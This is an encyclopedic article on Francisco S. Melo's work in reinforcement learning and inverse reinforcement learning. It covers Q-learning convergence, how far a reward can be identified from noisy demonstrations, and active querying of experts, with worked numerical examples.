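# Francisco S. Melo on inverse reinforcement learning and active reward learning

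## Melo's career and the problem of learning a goal from behaviour

Francisco S. Melo (born 1977) is a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and at INESC-ID, a Lisbon research institute for electrical engineering and computer science. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards how to act, and on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. IRL is useful when people can show a task more easily than they can write it as a formula. A machine that has inferred the goal can also make a new plan when the situation changes, which is hard for one that only copies movements. In 2009, Melo, Manuel Lopes and Luis Montesano published what they called the first active learning algorithm for IRL, in which the learner chooses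 which demonstrations to ask for.

Melo received his degree in electrical and computer engineering in 2001 and his doctorate in 2007, both from Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), according to the school's profile of him, *Vice-President for Academic Affairs*. His address in those years was IST's Institute for Systems and Robotics, as on Melo and Ribeiro (2007), *Convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University in 2008 and 2009, joined INESC-ID in 2009 and began teaching at IST in 2010. He is now a full professor, heads INESC-ID's group on AI for people and society, and is IST's vice-president for academic affairs for the 2024–2027 term. He is also listed as a member of ELLIS, the European network of machine-learning researchers, in its profile *Francisco S. Melo*.

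In an interview with his institute, INESC-ID (*Francisco S. Melo*, 28 July 2021), Melo said that current methods need "absurd amounts of data and computation", which shuts out institutions with small budgets and makes published results hard to reproduce. He also pointed to models that people cannot interpret, and therefore may not trust, and algorithms that repeat the human biases in their data. Carvalho, Melo and Santos wrote in the broader-impact section of *A new convergent variant of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2020) that many of AI's practical successes lack an equally solid theory, and that this gap is notorious in reinforcement learning. The interview does not cover AI risk, alignment or regulation, so this account of Melo's work relies on his research papers.

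### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of those papers start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

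Suppose a robot can be in a hall or at a charging dock, and at each step it either stays or moves to the other place. It receives a reward of 1 each time it stays at the dock and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Staying at the dock forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The Q-function gives the expected discounted reward of taking a particular action now and then following a given policy, by default the optimal one. In the hall, moving to the dock earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10 one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting a step in the hall first has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the dock, leaving has a Q-value of 8.1 and staying has a Q-value of 10. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the highest Q-value in that state, so it is −0.9 for waiting in the hall and −1.9 for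 leaving the dock.

### From behaviour back to the reward

IRL reverses this calculation. The learner knows the states, the actions and how the actions change the state. It also has a demonstration, which is a set of state-action pairs from a person or other expert. It looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be good.

Far too many rewards fit the demonstrated behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action then has a Q-value of zero and every policy is optimal. Multiplying a reward by any positive number doesn't change the best policy. A more troubling problem is that rewards representing different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the robot earns nothing at the dock and instead loses 1 for every step it begins in the hall. The best policy is still to go to the dock and stay there. Now add a cupboard that carries neither reward nor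 penalty. Under the first reward the robot should leave the cupboard for the dock, while under the second the cupboard is as good as the dock. Even flawless behaviour in the original two rooms can't show which reward is right, so an IRL method needs some further assumption.

One such assumption, which runs through much of this literature, is that the expert makes mistakes and makes costly ones less often. In the noisy-demonstrator model the expert in state x picks action a with probability

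P(a | x) = exp(η Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q(x, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number η sets how reliable the expert is. At η = 0 the choice is random, and as η grows the expert settles on the best action. Only differences between Q-values matter, so the formula works equally well with advantages. For the robot, with η = 1, it gives the following.

| Choice | Q-value, dock reward | Q-value, hall penalty | Chance, dock reward | Chance, hall penalty |
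|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, move to the dock | 9 | −1 | 71% | 71% |
| In the hall, stay | 8.1 | −1.9 | 29% | 29% |
| At the dock, stay | 10 | 0 | 87% | 71% |
| At the dock, leave | 8.1 | −0.9 | 13% | 29% |

If the expert often wanders off the dock, that is therefore evidence for the hall penalty, while rarely wandering off is evidence for the dock reward. Under the all-zero reward, the expert would choose actions uniformly at random, so a consistent demonstration is strong evidence against it. Mistakes thus provide information about the reward that perfect behaviour would not. This helps only if the model is roughly true of the person, and some ambiguity remains because doubling every reward and halving η produces exactly the same behaviour.

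### When Q-learning converges

To use this model, a learner needs Q-values for every candidate reward. It can calculate them with simple arithmetic in a two-room world, but must estimate them in a large one. In his early theoretical work, Melo studied when a standard method for estimating them is reliable.

Q-learning estimates the Q-function from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in state y, the learner computes

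δ = r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

and adds α δ to its estimate of Q(x, a), where α is a small step size. The first two terms form a target, built from what the learner currently believes about the next state. If the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, and tries them all often enough, the estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions on the step sizes.

Such a table isn't feasible when there are very many states. A common substitute describes each state-action pair by a list of features φ and estimates the Q-value as their weighted sum, φᵀθ, where θ is the list of weights. Each update then adds α φ(x, a) δ to the weights. But changing a weight changes the estimates for many states at once, including the estimates used to compute the next target.

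A two-state example due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how Q-learning with linear function approximation can diverge. The only action always leads to the second state and the reward is always zero, so the true Q-values are zero. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, which makes the estimates w and 2w. With step size α and discount γ, an update in the first state changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, and one in the second changes it by 4α(γ − 1)w. If the two states are updated equally often, the average change is α(6γ − 5)w/2. The weight therefore shrinks to zero, the correct answer, when γ is below 5/6 and grows without limit when γ is above 5/6. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, a hundred updates of each state in alternation bring the weight to about 37. Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023), in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function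 approximation*, ran the example at a discount of 0.9 and saw the same divergence. The feature can represent the right answer exactly, with w = 0. The weight diverges because the first state is updated as often as the second, whereas a robot in this world would spend almost all its time in the second.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, looked for conditions that exclude such behaviour. They assumed a fixed learning policy that tries every action, and data that arrive at the frequencies with which this policy visits states in the long run (the two-state example, with its equal updates, breaks that second assumption). Their condition compares two matrices. Σ_π is the average of φφᵀ over the actions the learning policy takes. Σ_greedy(θ) is the same average over the actions that look best under the weights θ. In a corrected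 version of the paper, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2026) require that for every θ

Σ_π ≥ 2(1 + κ) γ² Σ_greedy(θ),

where κ is a positive margin and "≥" means that the left side minus the right has no negative eigenvalue. In words: take any weighted sum of the features. Its average square over the actions actually tried must exceed its average square over the greedy actions by a factor of more than 2γ². The original condition had γ² alone, without the 2.

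The proof tracks the distance between two copies of the learner that start from different weights. The current estimates reduce this distance at a rate that depends on Σ_π, and the targets can increase it at a rate that depends on γ and Σ_greedy. If the first effect is always stronger, both copies converge to the same weights, at which the estimated Q-function equals the best weighted-sum approximation to its own one-step update.

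The 2008 paper already called its milder condition "quite restrictive". With γ near 1, that condition required a learning policy close to the greedy policy the algorithm is supposed to find. The corrected condition is harder to meet. Where the two matrices coincide, it reduces to 2(1 + κ)γ² ≤ 1, which no discount above about 0.71 satisfies. So at a discount of 0.9, the theorem does not guarantee convergence even for a learner whose data match the greedy actions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Q-learning may well converge without it. It remains true that the more the future counts, the less safely experience gathered under one policy supports conclusions about another.

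The same paper's second theorem is about SARSA, a variant whose target uses the action the learner takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. In the corrected version, which covers finite state spaces, SARSA converges if the learner's policy changes smoothly enough as the weights change. But to approach the optimal Q-function, the learner has to phase out its random exploration. Its policy then becomes greedy, and a greedy policy changes abruptly whenever two actions swap rank, so the smoothness condition no longer holds.

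Melo returned to the problem with Diogo Carvalho and Pedro Santos. Their 2020 algorithm, coupled Q-learning, borrows an idea from DQN, DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning system, which computes its targets from a second copy of the network that is rarely updated. Coupled Q-learning keeps two sets of weights, v and u. The main weights v move quickly toward targets computed from u, while u moves slowly toward the average of the feature vector φ times the main estimate. Because u hardly changes while v adjusts, the targets stay nearly fixed. They proved that the algorithm converges for samples drawn independently from any fixed distribution, provided that the features are linearly independent and each feature vector has length at most 1. These requirements are far milder than the 2008 condition. The algorithm also converged in the two-state example where ordinary Q-learning diverged.

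The solution it converges to is less satisfactory. Suppose the features are orthogonal and equally active, so that their average product matrix is σ times the identity, which is the case covered by the paper's error bound. A little algebra shows that the main weights then solve a problem with discount σγ instead of γ. Because the paper limits feature length, σ is at most 1/K when there are K features. With two features and γ = 0.9, the learner in effect plans with a discount of 0.45 or less. For rewards of at most 1, the bound then allows an error of 90 or more, although no true Q-value can exceed 10. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) accordingly lists the method among those that modify the problem's discount factor. The two-state test could not have revealed this change because its rewards are zero, which makes the answer zero at every discount.

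A test with real rewards gave mixed results. Carvalho and colleagues compared three algorithms on the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, using twelve choices of features. Coupled Q-learning had the best average in five, Greedy-GQ in five and plain Q-learning in two, though plain Q-learning had the best score of all. Most of the gaps between algorithms were smaller than the spread between runs. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) found it unclear whether coupled Q-learning had major benefits over existing work.

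Regularization is a simpler way to achieve stability. In *Regularized Q-learning*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2022) proved that adding a penalty on the weights is enough for convergence. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, subtracting αcw at each update prevents divergence for any c above 0.2. But the penalty pulls the weights toward zero even when zero is the wrong answer. By 2023, Carvalho, Santos and Melo had grouped their own 2020 algorithm with regularized Q-learning, among variants that reach biased solutions without good performance guarantees.

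Their replacement, multi Q-learning, keeps the discount unchanged but uses a target that includes n steps of reward before adding the learner's own estimate. Any error in that estimate is therefore multiplied by γⁿ instead of γ. For large enough n, the process converges to a single answer, which approaches the best approximation the features allow as n grows. Carvalho and colleagues needed n = 4 on the two-state example. Their general formula gives n = 12, though they do not claim that it is the tightest possible.

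The drawback is the amount of computation. To build one target, the algorithm tries every sequence of n actions, which requires a simulator or a learned model of the world. The mountain car has three actions, so there are 81 sequences at n = 4 and more than half a million at n = 12.

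## Inferring a reward from an imperfect demonstration

A robot watching a person sees objects move, but it isn't given a list of states and actions. It has to work out which of its own actions would have had the same result before it can infer what the person was trying to do. *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, October 2007) presented a system that does both. The system ran on Baltazar, a humanoid torso with one arm, one hand and a two-camera head.

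### From movement to reward on a real robot

Baltazar first learned about objects by handling them with three basic actions: grasp, tap and touch. It recorded each object's colour, shape and size, and how each action affected the object's velocity, its contact with the hand and its distance from the hand. From these records it learned a Bayesian network, a graph of which quantities depend on which, together with the probabilities. Lopes and colleagues call these relations affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment lets an agent do.

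The network predicts the effects of an action on an object. It also gives the probability of each action from the object and the effects, and Baltazar takes the most probable one as what the person did.

The task was a small recycling game. Two slots in front of the robot could each hold a box, a small ball, a large ball or nothing. The robot had to drop boxes in a container, tap small balls off the table and touch large balls, which a person then removed. The game has six actions, three for each slot, and 17 states, one for each of the 16 combinations of objects and one for failed actions. The network contains general knowledge about objects but nothing about this game, so a person had to turn its predictions into transition probabilities. In the resulting model, grasping a box clears its slot 55% of the time and tapping a small ball does so 64% of the time. One known flaw is that the model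 doesn't account for an object in the left slot, which usually stops a ball that the robot taps from the right.

The system inferred the goal using Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, within the formalism of *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors* by Melo, Lopes and colleagues (2007). Each candidate reward assigned one number to each state. For each candidate, the system computed the Q-values, then the probability that a noisy demonstrator would have chosen each demonstrated action, and multiplied these probabilities. It could not try every candidate, so it used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time among the more probable rewards. All rewards started out equally probable, so the system selected the one that best explained the demonstration and planned for that.

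When two correct demonstrations gave different actions for some states, Baltazar learned an optimal policy that used one of the demonstrated actions in each of those states. In a harder test, the demonstration omitted the state with a single large ball on the right and wrongly showed a grasp in the state with two large balls. Baltazar still learned to touch a ball in both states because its rewards are assigned to states. Baltazar inferred from the other examples that cleared slots are valuable, and in its model touching is the way to clear a large ball.

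Baltazar misidentified 10–15% of a person's actions because it had learned by watching its own arm and saw the person's movements from outside. Lopes and colleagues therefore tested the learning step on 45 state-action pairs from three optimal policies, increasing the share of misidentified actions and running the test 100 times at each level. With up to 15% misidentified, only about 1% of the actions in the learned policy were wrong. This result is reassuring if the errors are scattered, but Baltazar's accuracy varied with the action, the person and the speed of the movement. A robot that regularly mistook one action for another would collect the same wrong evidence every time.

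### What a demonstration can determine

The random walk is slow, and Melo and Lopes (2013) later wrote in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it takes a lot of computation because it has to sample so many rewards. The system also kept only one reward, which doesn't show how many others would have done as well. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), in *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, instead gave a formula for the whole set of rewards that fit a demonstration.

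The analysis starts from the Bellman equation, by which an action's Q-value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Solving for the reward gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) max_b Q(y, b).

Now split each Q-value into V(x), the value of the best action in state x, and the advantage A(x, a). The equation becomes

r(x, a) = A(x, a) + V(x) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y).

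For any state values V, and any advantages A that are never positive and are zero for at least one action in each state, the formula gives a reward for which those values and advantages are correct. So to find the rewards that fit a demonstration, we only need to work out what it implies about A and V.

| What the learner knows about a state | Advantages in that state | State value |
|---|---|---|
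| How often a noisy expert picks each action | Fixed | Free |
| Which actions a flawless expert takes | Zero for those actions, zero or below for the rest | Free |
| Nothing | Zero for at least one action, zero or below for the rest | Free |

A noisy expert reveals more about the reward than a flawless one, because the noisy-demonstrator model bases choice probabilities on advantages, which can then be recovered with a logarithm. An action's advantage is 1/η times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most frequent action. Suppose an expert with η = 2 picks one action 80% of the time and the other 20%. The advantages are then 0 and ½ log(0.2/0.8), or about −0.69. A flawless expert would have shown only which action is better, a limitation that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes for greedy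 experts.

The state values can be chosen freely in every row. If V is zero everywhere, the two rewards equal the advantages, 0 and −0.69. Suppose instead that this state has value 3, the favoured action leads to a state with value 5, the other leads to a state with value 2, and γ is 0.9. The rewards are then 0 + 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 for the favoured action and −0.69 + 3 − 1.8 = 0.51 for the other. The favoured action now has the lower immediate reward but makes up for it by leading to a state with a higher value. Both reward functions produce the same 80/20 split.

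This freedom is a form of reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding γΥ(y) − Υ(x) to the reward for each step from x to y leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any function Υ of the state. In the formula above, Υ is −V.

It follows that every policy, however pointless, is optimal for some reward that depends on both state and action. With V set to zero, one such reward gives 0 to the actions the policy takes and −1 to all others. Unlike the all-zero reward, it makes every other action strictly worse. Observing someone's behaviour in a known environment therefore can never rule out that they are pursuing a goal, unless the learner restricts what counts as a goal.

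Choosing V = 0 is convenient but has a serious drawback. The best action in every state then has a reward of exactly 0 and no action has a higher one, so the learner has no reason to look ahead. It repeats the expert's usual action in each state even if the world changes. In the two-room example, the robot should leave the hall for the charging dock. If someone swaps its two controls, so that "move" now keeps it where it is, a robot with V = 0 stays in the hall and issues "move" forever. A robot that had learned the hall penalty would replan and leave. A reward with V = 0 is in effect a copied policy, which can't adapt to new dynamics, as Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) point out. The practical benefit of IRL therefore depends on getting V right.

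Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a similar formula for an expert who values randomness in its own choices and accounts for it when planning. The reward is again a multiple of the logarithm of the action probabilities plus the same terms in V, and V is again arbitrary. They explain that V is arbitrary because n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards, while the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. They also note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods, a popular family that models the expert as random in this way, implicitly assume that V is constant and therefore that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

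They found that the learner can remove the ambiguity and recover the reward up to a constant if the same person pursues the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Each demonstration gives its own expression for the reward, and setting the two equal produces nk equations for 2n unknown state values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of identifiability result from finite state and action spaces to much more general ones.

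### Rewards that depend only on the state

Baltazar had one environment and still recovered a useful goal, because its designers allowed only rewards that depend on the state. Ng and Stuart Russell had made the same restriction in 2000, in one of the earliest machine-learning papers on IRL, for an expert who always takes an optimal action. Their solution set follows from the 2010 formula. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and P_a the matrix for always taking action a. If the reward is the same for every action in a state, the state values must be V = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r, and the requirement that no advantage be positive becomes

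(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

The states that the expert's action leads to must be, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere also meets this condition, so Ng and Russell used linear programming to pick the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

With a noisy expert, there may be no reward that depends only on the state and fits the expert's behavior. In the two-room world, the choice in either room only determines whether the expert is in the hall or at the dock on the next step. Under a state-only reward, the gap between the two Q-values is therefore the same in both rooms, and so are the choice probabilities. No state-only reward fits an expert who, as the dock reward predicts, goes from the hall to the dock 71% of the time but stays at the dock 87% of the time. The dock reward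 can produce different probabilities in the two rooms because it rewards staying at the dock rather than being there. Cao and colleagues give a general test for when a state-only reward exists.

The restriction also let Baltazar depart from a bad example. Without it, nothing ties one state to another, and every reward in the 2010 set makes the expert's most frequent action optimal in each state that the learner observed with noise. If a person grasps the large ball more often than touching it, grasping becomes the goal in that state, whatever V is.

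### When the data mislead

Small samples cause trouble even when the expert is good, because an action that never appears in a state gets an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Melo and colleagues tested their analysis on a problem with four states, five actions and 20 samples. Such a problem has 20 state-action pairs, so the samples can cover them all only if each pair appears exactly once. A learner in this position therefore needs a prior, such as a few imaginary observations of every action.

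Suppose an expert takes the same action five times out of five in a state with five actions, and η is 2. A prior that adds one imaginary observation per action gives each unseen action an advantage of about −0.90, while a prior that adds a tenth of an observation gives about −1.97. The seen action ranks above the others because of the data, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the prior.

More data will not help when the most common action in the demonstrations is wrong. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge arithmetic done with five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the other four, so with all five present, 80% of the demonstrators got any given tool wrong. Kim and colleagues measured how often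 the learned model preferred a perfect answer to one with at most one error. Their method averaged 70%, while a maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%, below the 50% of a constant reward.

Their method belongs to a line of work on feasible reward sets. Researchers in this area accept that the reward cannot be identified from demonstrations alone, which is how the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes it. The learner instead estimates the set of all rewards that explain the expert's behaviour and postpones choosing among them, as Metelli (2024) explains in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira had described such sets for a known environment. The newer work bounds how much data a learner needs when it must estimate both the environment and the expert's policy. It also shows that extra demonstrations from worse experts can shrink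 the set if the learner knows how far from optimal those experts may be.

Kim and colleagues do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Someone sets a number ε_k for each demonstrator k, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's return is within their ε_k of the best possible return. This limits each demonstrator's total shortfall without assuming that the most common action is best, so a rare correct action can still earn more than a common mistake. A constant reward always meets these limits, so the learner picks, from the rewards it has kept, the one that most favours the demonstrators, on average, over a baseline policy known to be worse.

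In a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, where zero is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, while the maximum-entropy baseline barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. Twenty partial experts can therefore replace a complete one, provided the declared bounds are true. A bound that is too tight can exclude the real reward, and people will rarely know the right bounds in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance, but they leave a more principled method to future work.

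Sometimes the expert acts correctly but the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A when a patient's blood pressure is low, which happens 25% of the time, and treatment B when it is high. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors appear to give identical patients A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. With η = 2, the 2010 formula would give A an advantage of −0.55 for every patient, including those who need it.

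Benac and colleagues first fit an ordinary reward to the recorded data. They then freeze it and look for the smallest adjustments, one set per patient history, that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. In their experiments, the adjustments grew with the amount of relevant information missing and stayed small when the missing information did not matter. The size of the adjustments does not show what is missing, and it is informative only if the doctors really were near-optimal. Benac and colleagues assume they were, but the data cannot be used to check this, because the same records would result if a quarter of the prescriptions were mistakes.

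### Copying the expert with a better notion of similarity

In 2010 Melo also worked on a method that learns from demonstrations without inferring a reward. The simplest alternative to IRL is classification, in which the learner treats each demonstrated state as an example and its action as the label. An ordinary classifier has trouble in new states because it relies on how similar states look. Two positions in a maze may be a centimetre apart but on opposite sides of a wall, so the right actions differ completely.

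Melo and Lopes (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, replaced this with a distance derived from the MDP itself. Under such metrics, two states are close if actions taken in them have similar consequences, now and later. In 2008, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden had defined one that also recognises when different actions play the same role in two states, as "left" and "right" do in mirror-image corridors. They proved that the distance between two states limits how much their optimal values can differ. Melo and Lopes used such distances in a kernel classifier that gives more weight to demonstrated states closer to the one being classified. They reported that it generalised better than supervised methods that ignore the MDP, and about as well as IRL methods while needing much less online computation.

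The saving applies once the learner has the distances, which can take a lot of computation to obtain. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, object that the metric requires "the knowledge of the whole dynamics". The Bayesian IRL on Baltazar also needed a transition model, but the usual appeal of a classifier is that it doesn't need one. Standard metrics also compare rewards, which a learner with only a demonstration doesn't know. Comparing transitions alone may not be enough. In the two-room world, the hall and the dock have mirror-image dynamics, yet the expert leaves one and stays in the other.

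Piot and colleagues built the inverse Bellman equation into the classifier instead. Their algorithm learns a score for each action and treats the scores as Q-values. For each recorded transition from state x to state y under action a, it computes the reward that the scores imply, Q(x, a) − γ max_b Q(y, b), and penalises its absolute value. This favours policies that some sparse reward could explain, and it requires only sampled transitions, not a metric or a full model. The preference for sparse rewards is an assumption about the task, which they chose because plain classification had performed worst with sparse rewards in their earlier experiments. The training objective is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution.

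## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A person showing a robot a task may repeat the easy parts many times and skip the one situation that would make the task clear. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) aimed to save the expert's effort by letting the learner choose which situations to ask about. The learner starts with a small demonstration, then picks a state and asks the expert what to do there.

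### Asking where the candidate rewards disagree

The learner knows how actions change the state and uses Bayesian IRL with the noisy-demonstrator model. It then repeats five steps:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo.
2. Solve the MDP for each reward, which gives N policies.
3. For each action in each state, collect the N probabilities that these policies give it, and sort them into K equal bins between 0 and 1.
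4. Compute the entropy of the bins, −Σ_k μ(k) log μ(k), where μ(k) is the share of policies in bin k, and average it over the actions in the state.
5. Ask the expert about the state with the highest average, and add the answer to the demonstration.

Suppose the learner has drawn four rewards, whose optimal policies choose as follows in three states with two actions each.

| State | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Mean entropy |
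|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | left | right | right | 1 bit |
| B | left | left | left | right | 0.81 bits |
| C | left | left | left | left | 0 bits |

In state C the four rewards predict the same answer, so asking there would not help the learner choose between them. In state A any answer makes two of them less likely, so the learner asks about A. Suppose each reward implies that the expert picks the best action under that reward 90% of the time, and the expert answers "left". Rewards 1 and 2 rise from 25% to 45% each, and rewards 3 and 4 fall to 5% each. State A still has the highest entropy, at 0.47 bits against 0.29 for B, so the learner asks about it again in case the first answer was a mistake. This makes sense if the expert's mistakes are independent, as the model assumes. But a person who has misunderstood the situation will probably repeat the wrong answer, and the learner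 will treat the repetition as further evidence.

The criterion is based on actions because the learner can be unsure about the reward without being unsure what to do. In the two-room world, the dock reward and the hall penalty predict the same behaviour in the hall, so asking about the hall can't help the learner choose between them. It should ask about the cupboard, where their predictions differ.

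Queries also can't remove all doubt about the reward, because many rewards can fit even a fully known policy. Lopes and colleagues distinguished this ambiguity from uncertainty about the expert's policy, which more answers reduce, and their criterion addresses only the policy uncertainty.

### A cheaper version that can miss the right question

In a grid with 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 sampled rewards for step 1, and had to solve an MDP for each. Their faster version uses gradient ascent to find a reward that makes the demonstration as likely as possible, then samples only near that reward. This took about 50 gradient steps and 20 samples, or about 70 MDPs in all. They calculate the gradient as if the optimal policy stays the same when the reward changes slightly, which is accurate except where a tiny change in reward makes a different action best.

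Gradient ascent finds one peak of the posterior and may miss others. For example, a demonstration might show someone walking down a corridor towards a junction with a possible goal on each side. The posterior has a peak for each goal. If the learner samples only around the left-hand peak, every sampled policy turns left and the entropy at the junction is near zero, so the learner never requests a demonstration there. Lopes and colleagues acknowledged this risk but considered full sampling infeasible in large problems.

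### When choosing the questions helped

Their simplest test was a line of 21 states, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where the learner could move left or right. The reward was a quadratic function with its peak at 0.15, and the learner had to infer its two parameters. The initial demonstration covered the three states at each end, which placed the peak between −0.8 and 0.8. In the run they describe, the learner asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which no uncertainty about the policy remained. This is close to bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. The demonstration had left 15 states open, so the best move could switch from right to left at any of 16 places, and no method can always distinguish 16 possibilities with fewer than four two-way answers.

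The puddle world is a square in which the learner must reach a goal and avoid a puddle. The learner had to infer the location and value of each. It asked ten questions per round, and these clustered around the goal and the puddle. The experiment illustrated how the algorithm works but did not compare its questions with random ones.

Two grid experiments did include that comparison, each with 50 trials and the version of the algorithm that needs less computation. In a 15 × 15 grid, the learner knew that exactly one cell was the goal but not which one. Choosing its questions let it reach the same error with about a third of the samples that random questions required. Choosing the questions had no apparent advantage in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell could have any reward between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

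The difference comes from how much the learner can infer about other states from one answer. If there is a single goal cell, an expert's move north from one cell rules out many goals to the south, which settles the best action in many other cells. With independent rewards, the learner can infer little about other states, so it has to ask about nearly every one and the order hardly matters. Lopes and colleagues explained this by noting that unrestricted rewards can make any policy optimal. Strictly, that holds for rewards that depend on both state and action, and theirs depended only on the state. In a grid with reliable moves, no state-only reward can make it strictly best to walk in a circle around a block of four cells, because two opposite corners share the same two neighbours, and the first neighbour would have to be more valuable than the second for the move from one corner but less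 valuable for the move from the other. So their grid had some structure, but evidently too little for the learner to exploit.

Lopes again concluded in later workshop slides, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that prior knowledge about the form of the reward affects how useful active queries are. The slides also describe how to ask for whole trajectories by treating each state's entropy as a reward, finding the policy that collects the most of it, and asking for a demonstration along that path.

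### A guarantee on the number of questions

None of this showed how many questions would be enough. In 2013 Melo and Lopes bounded that number for a modified algorithm, GBS-IRL, which adapts Robert Nowak's generalized binary search. It starts with a finite set H of candidate rewards and reduces each to a classifier h that labels every state with the best action under that reward. Finding the reward then means finding the right classifier. The noise model is simpler than before because every wrong action has the same probability, however bad the mistake. After each answer, the learner raises the weight of the candidates that agree with it and lowers the weight of the rest.

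To choose a question, the learner computes for each state

W(x) = max_a Σ_h p(h) h(x, a),

where p(h) is the candidate's current weight and h(x, a) is 1 if the candidate considers a the best action in x and −1 otherwise. It asks where W is smallest, which is where even the most popular action has the least support. In the table above, W is 0 for state A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so the first question is the same as before.

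The proof requires one exception to this rule. States belong to the same group if every candidate gives the same answer in all of them, and two groups are neighbours if only one candidate's answer differs between them. If the weighted vote favours different actions in two neighbouring groups, and both votes are more decisive than the closest vote in any group, the learner asks about one of the two at random.

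The guarantee requires a chain of such neighbours between any two groups. The 21-state line has this property if each candidate is a place where the best move switches direction, since one step along the line crosses only one switch. A set containing every possible policy does not have it. The guarantee also requires that each candidate has a single best action in every state and that the learner overestimates the expert's error rate. The probability of having chosen the wrong candidate after t questions is then at most |H|(1 − λ)ᵗ, so the learner is right with probability above 1 − δ once

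t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ).

With two actions, a true error rate β and an assumed rate β̂ that are the same in every state, λ is

λ = (1 − 2β̂) × [(1 − β)/(1 − β̂) − β/β̂] × min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}.

The coherence c* reflects how well the states can distinguish the candidates. If some candidate recommends the same action in every state, c* is 1 and the bound is useless.

With 500 candidates, β = 0.1, β̂ = 0.2, c* of at most 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the first two factors give 0.6 × (1.125 − 0.5) = 0.375 and the last is 1/4, so λ is about 0.094. The logarithm of 500/0.05 is 9.21, and 99 questions suffice. With a million candidates, the number rises only to 180. If the expert never erred and each answer halved the list, nine questions would be enough to single out one of 500 candidates.

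If the learner assumes exactly the right error rate, the square bracket is zero and the bound is uninformative. This happens because the proof tracks the average odds against the true reward. When the noise model is exact, rare runs of misleading answers push those odds so high that their average never falls, even though the learner usually keeps improving.

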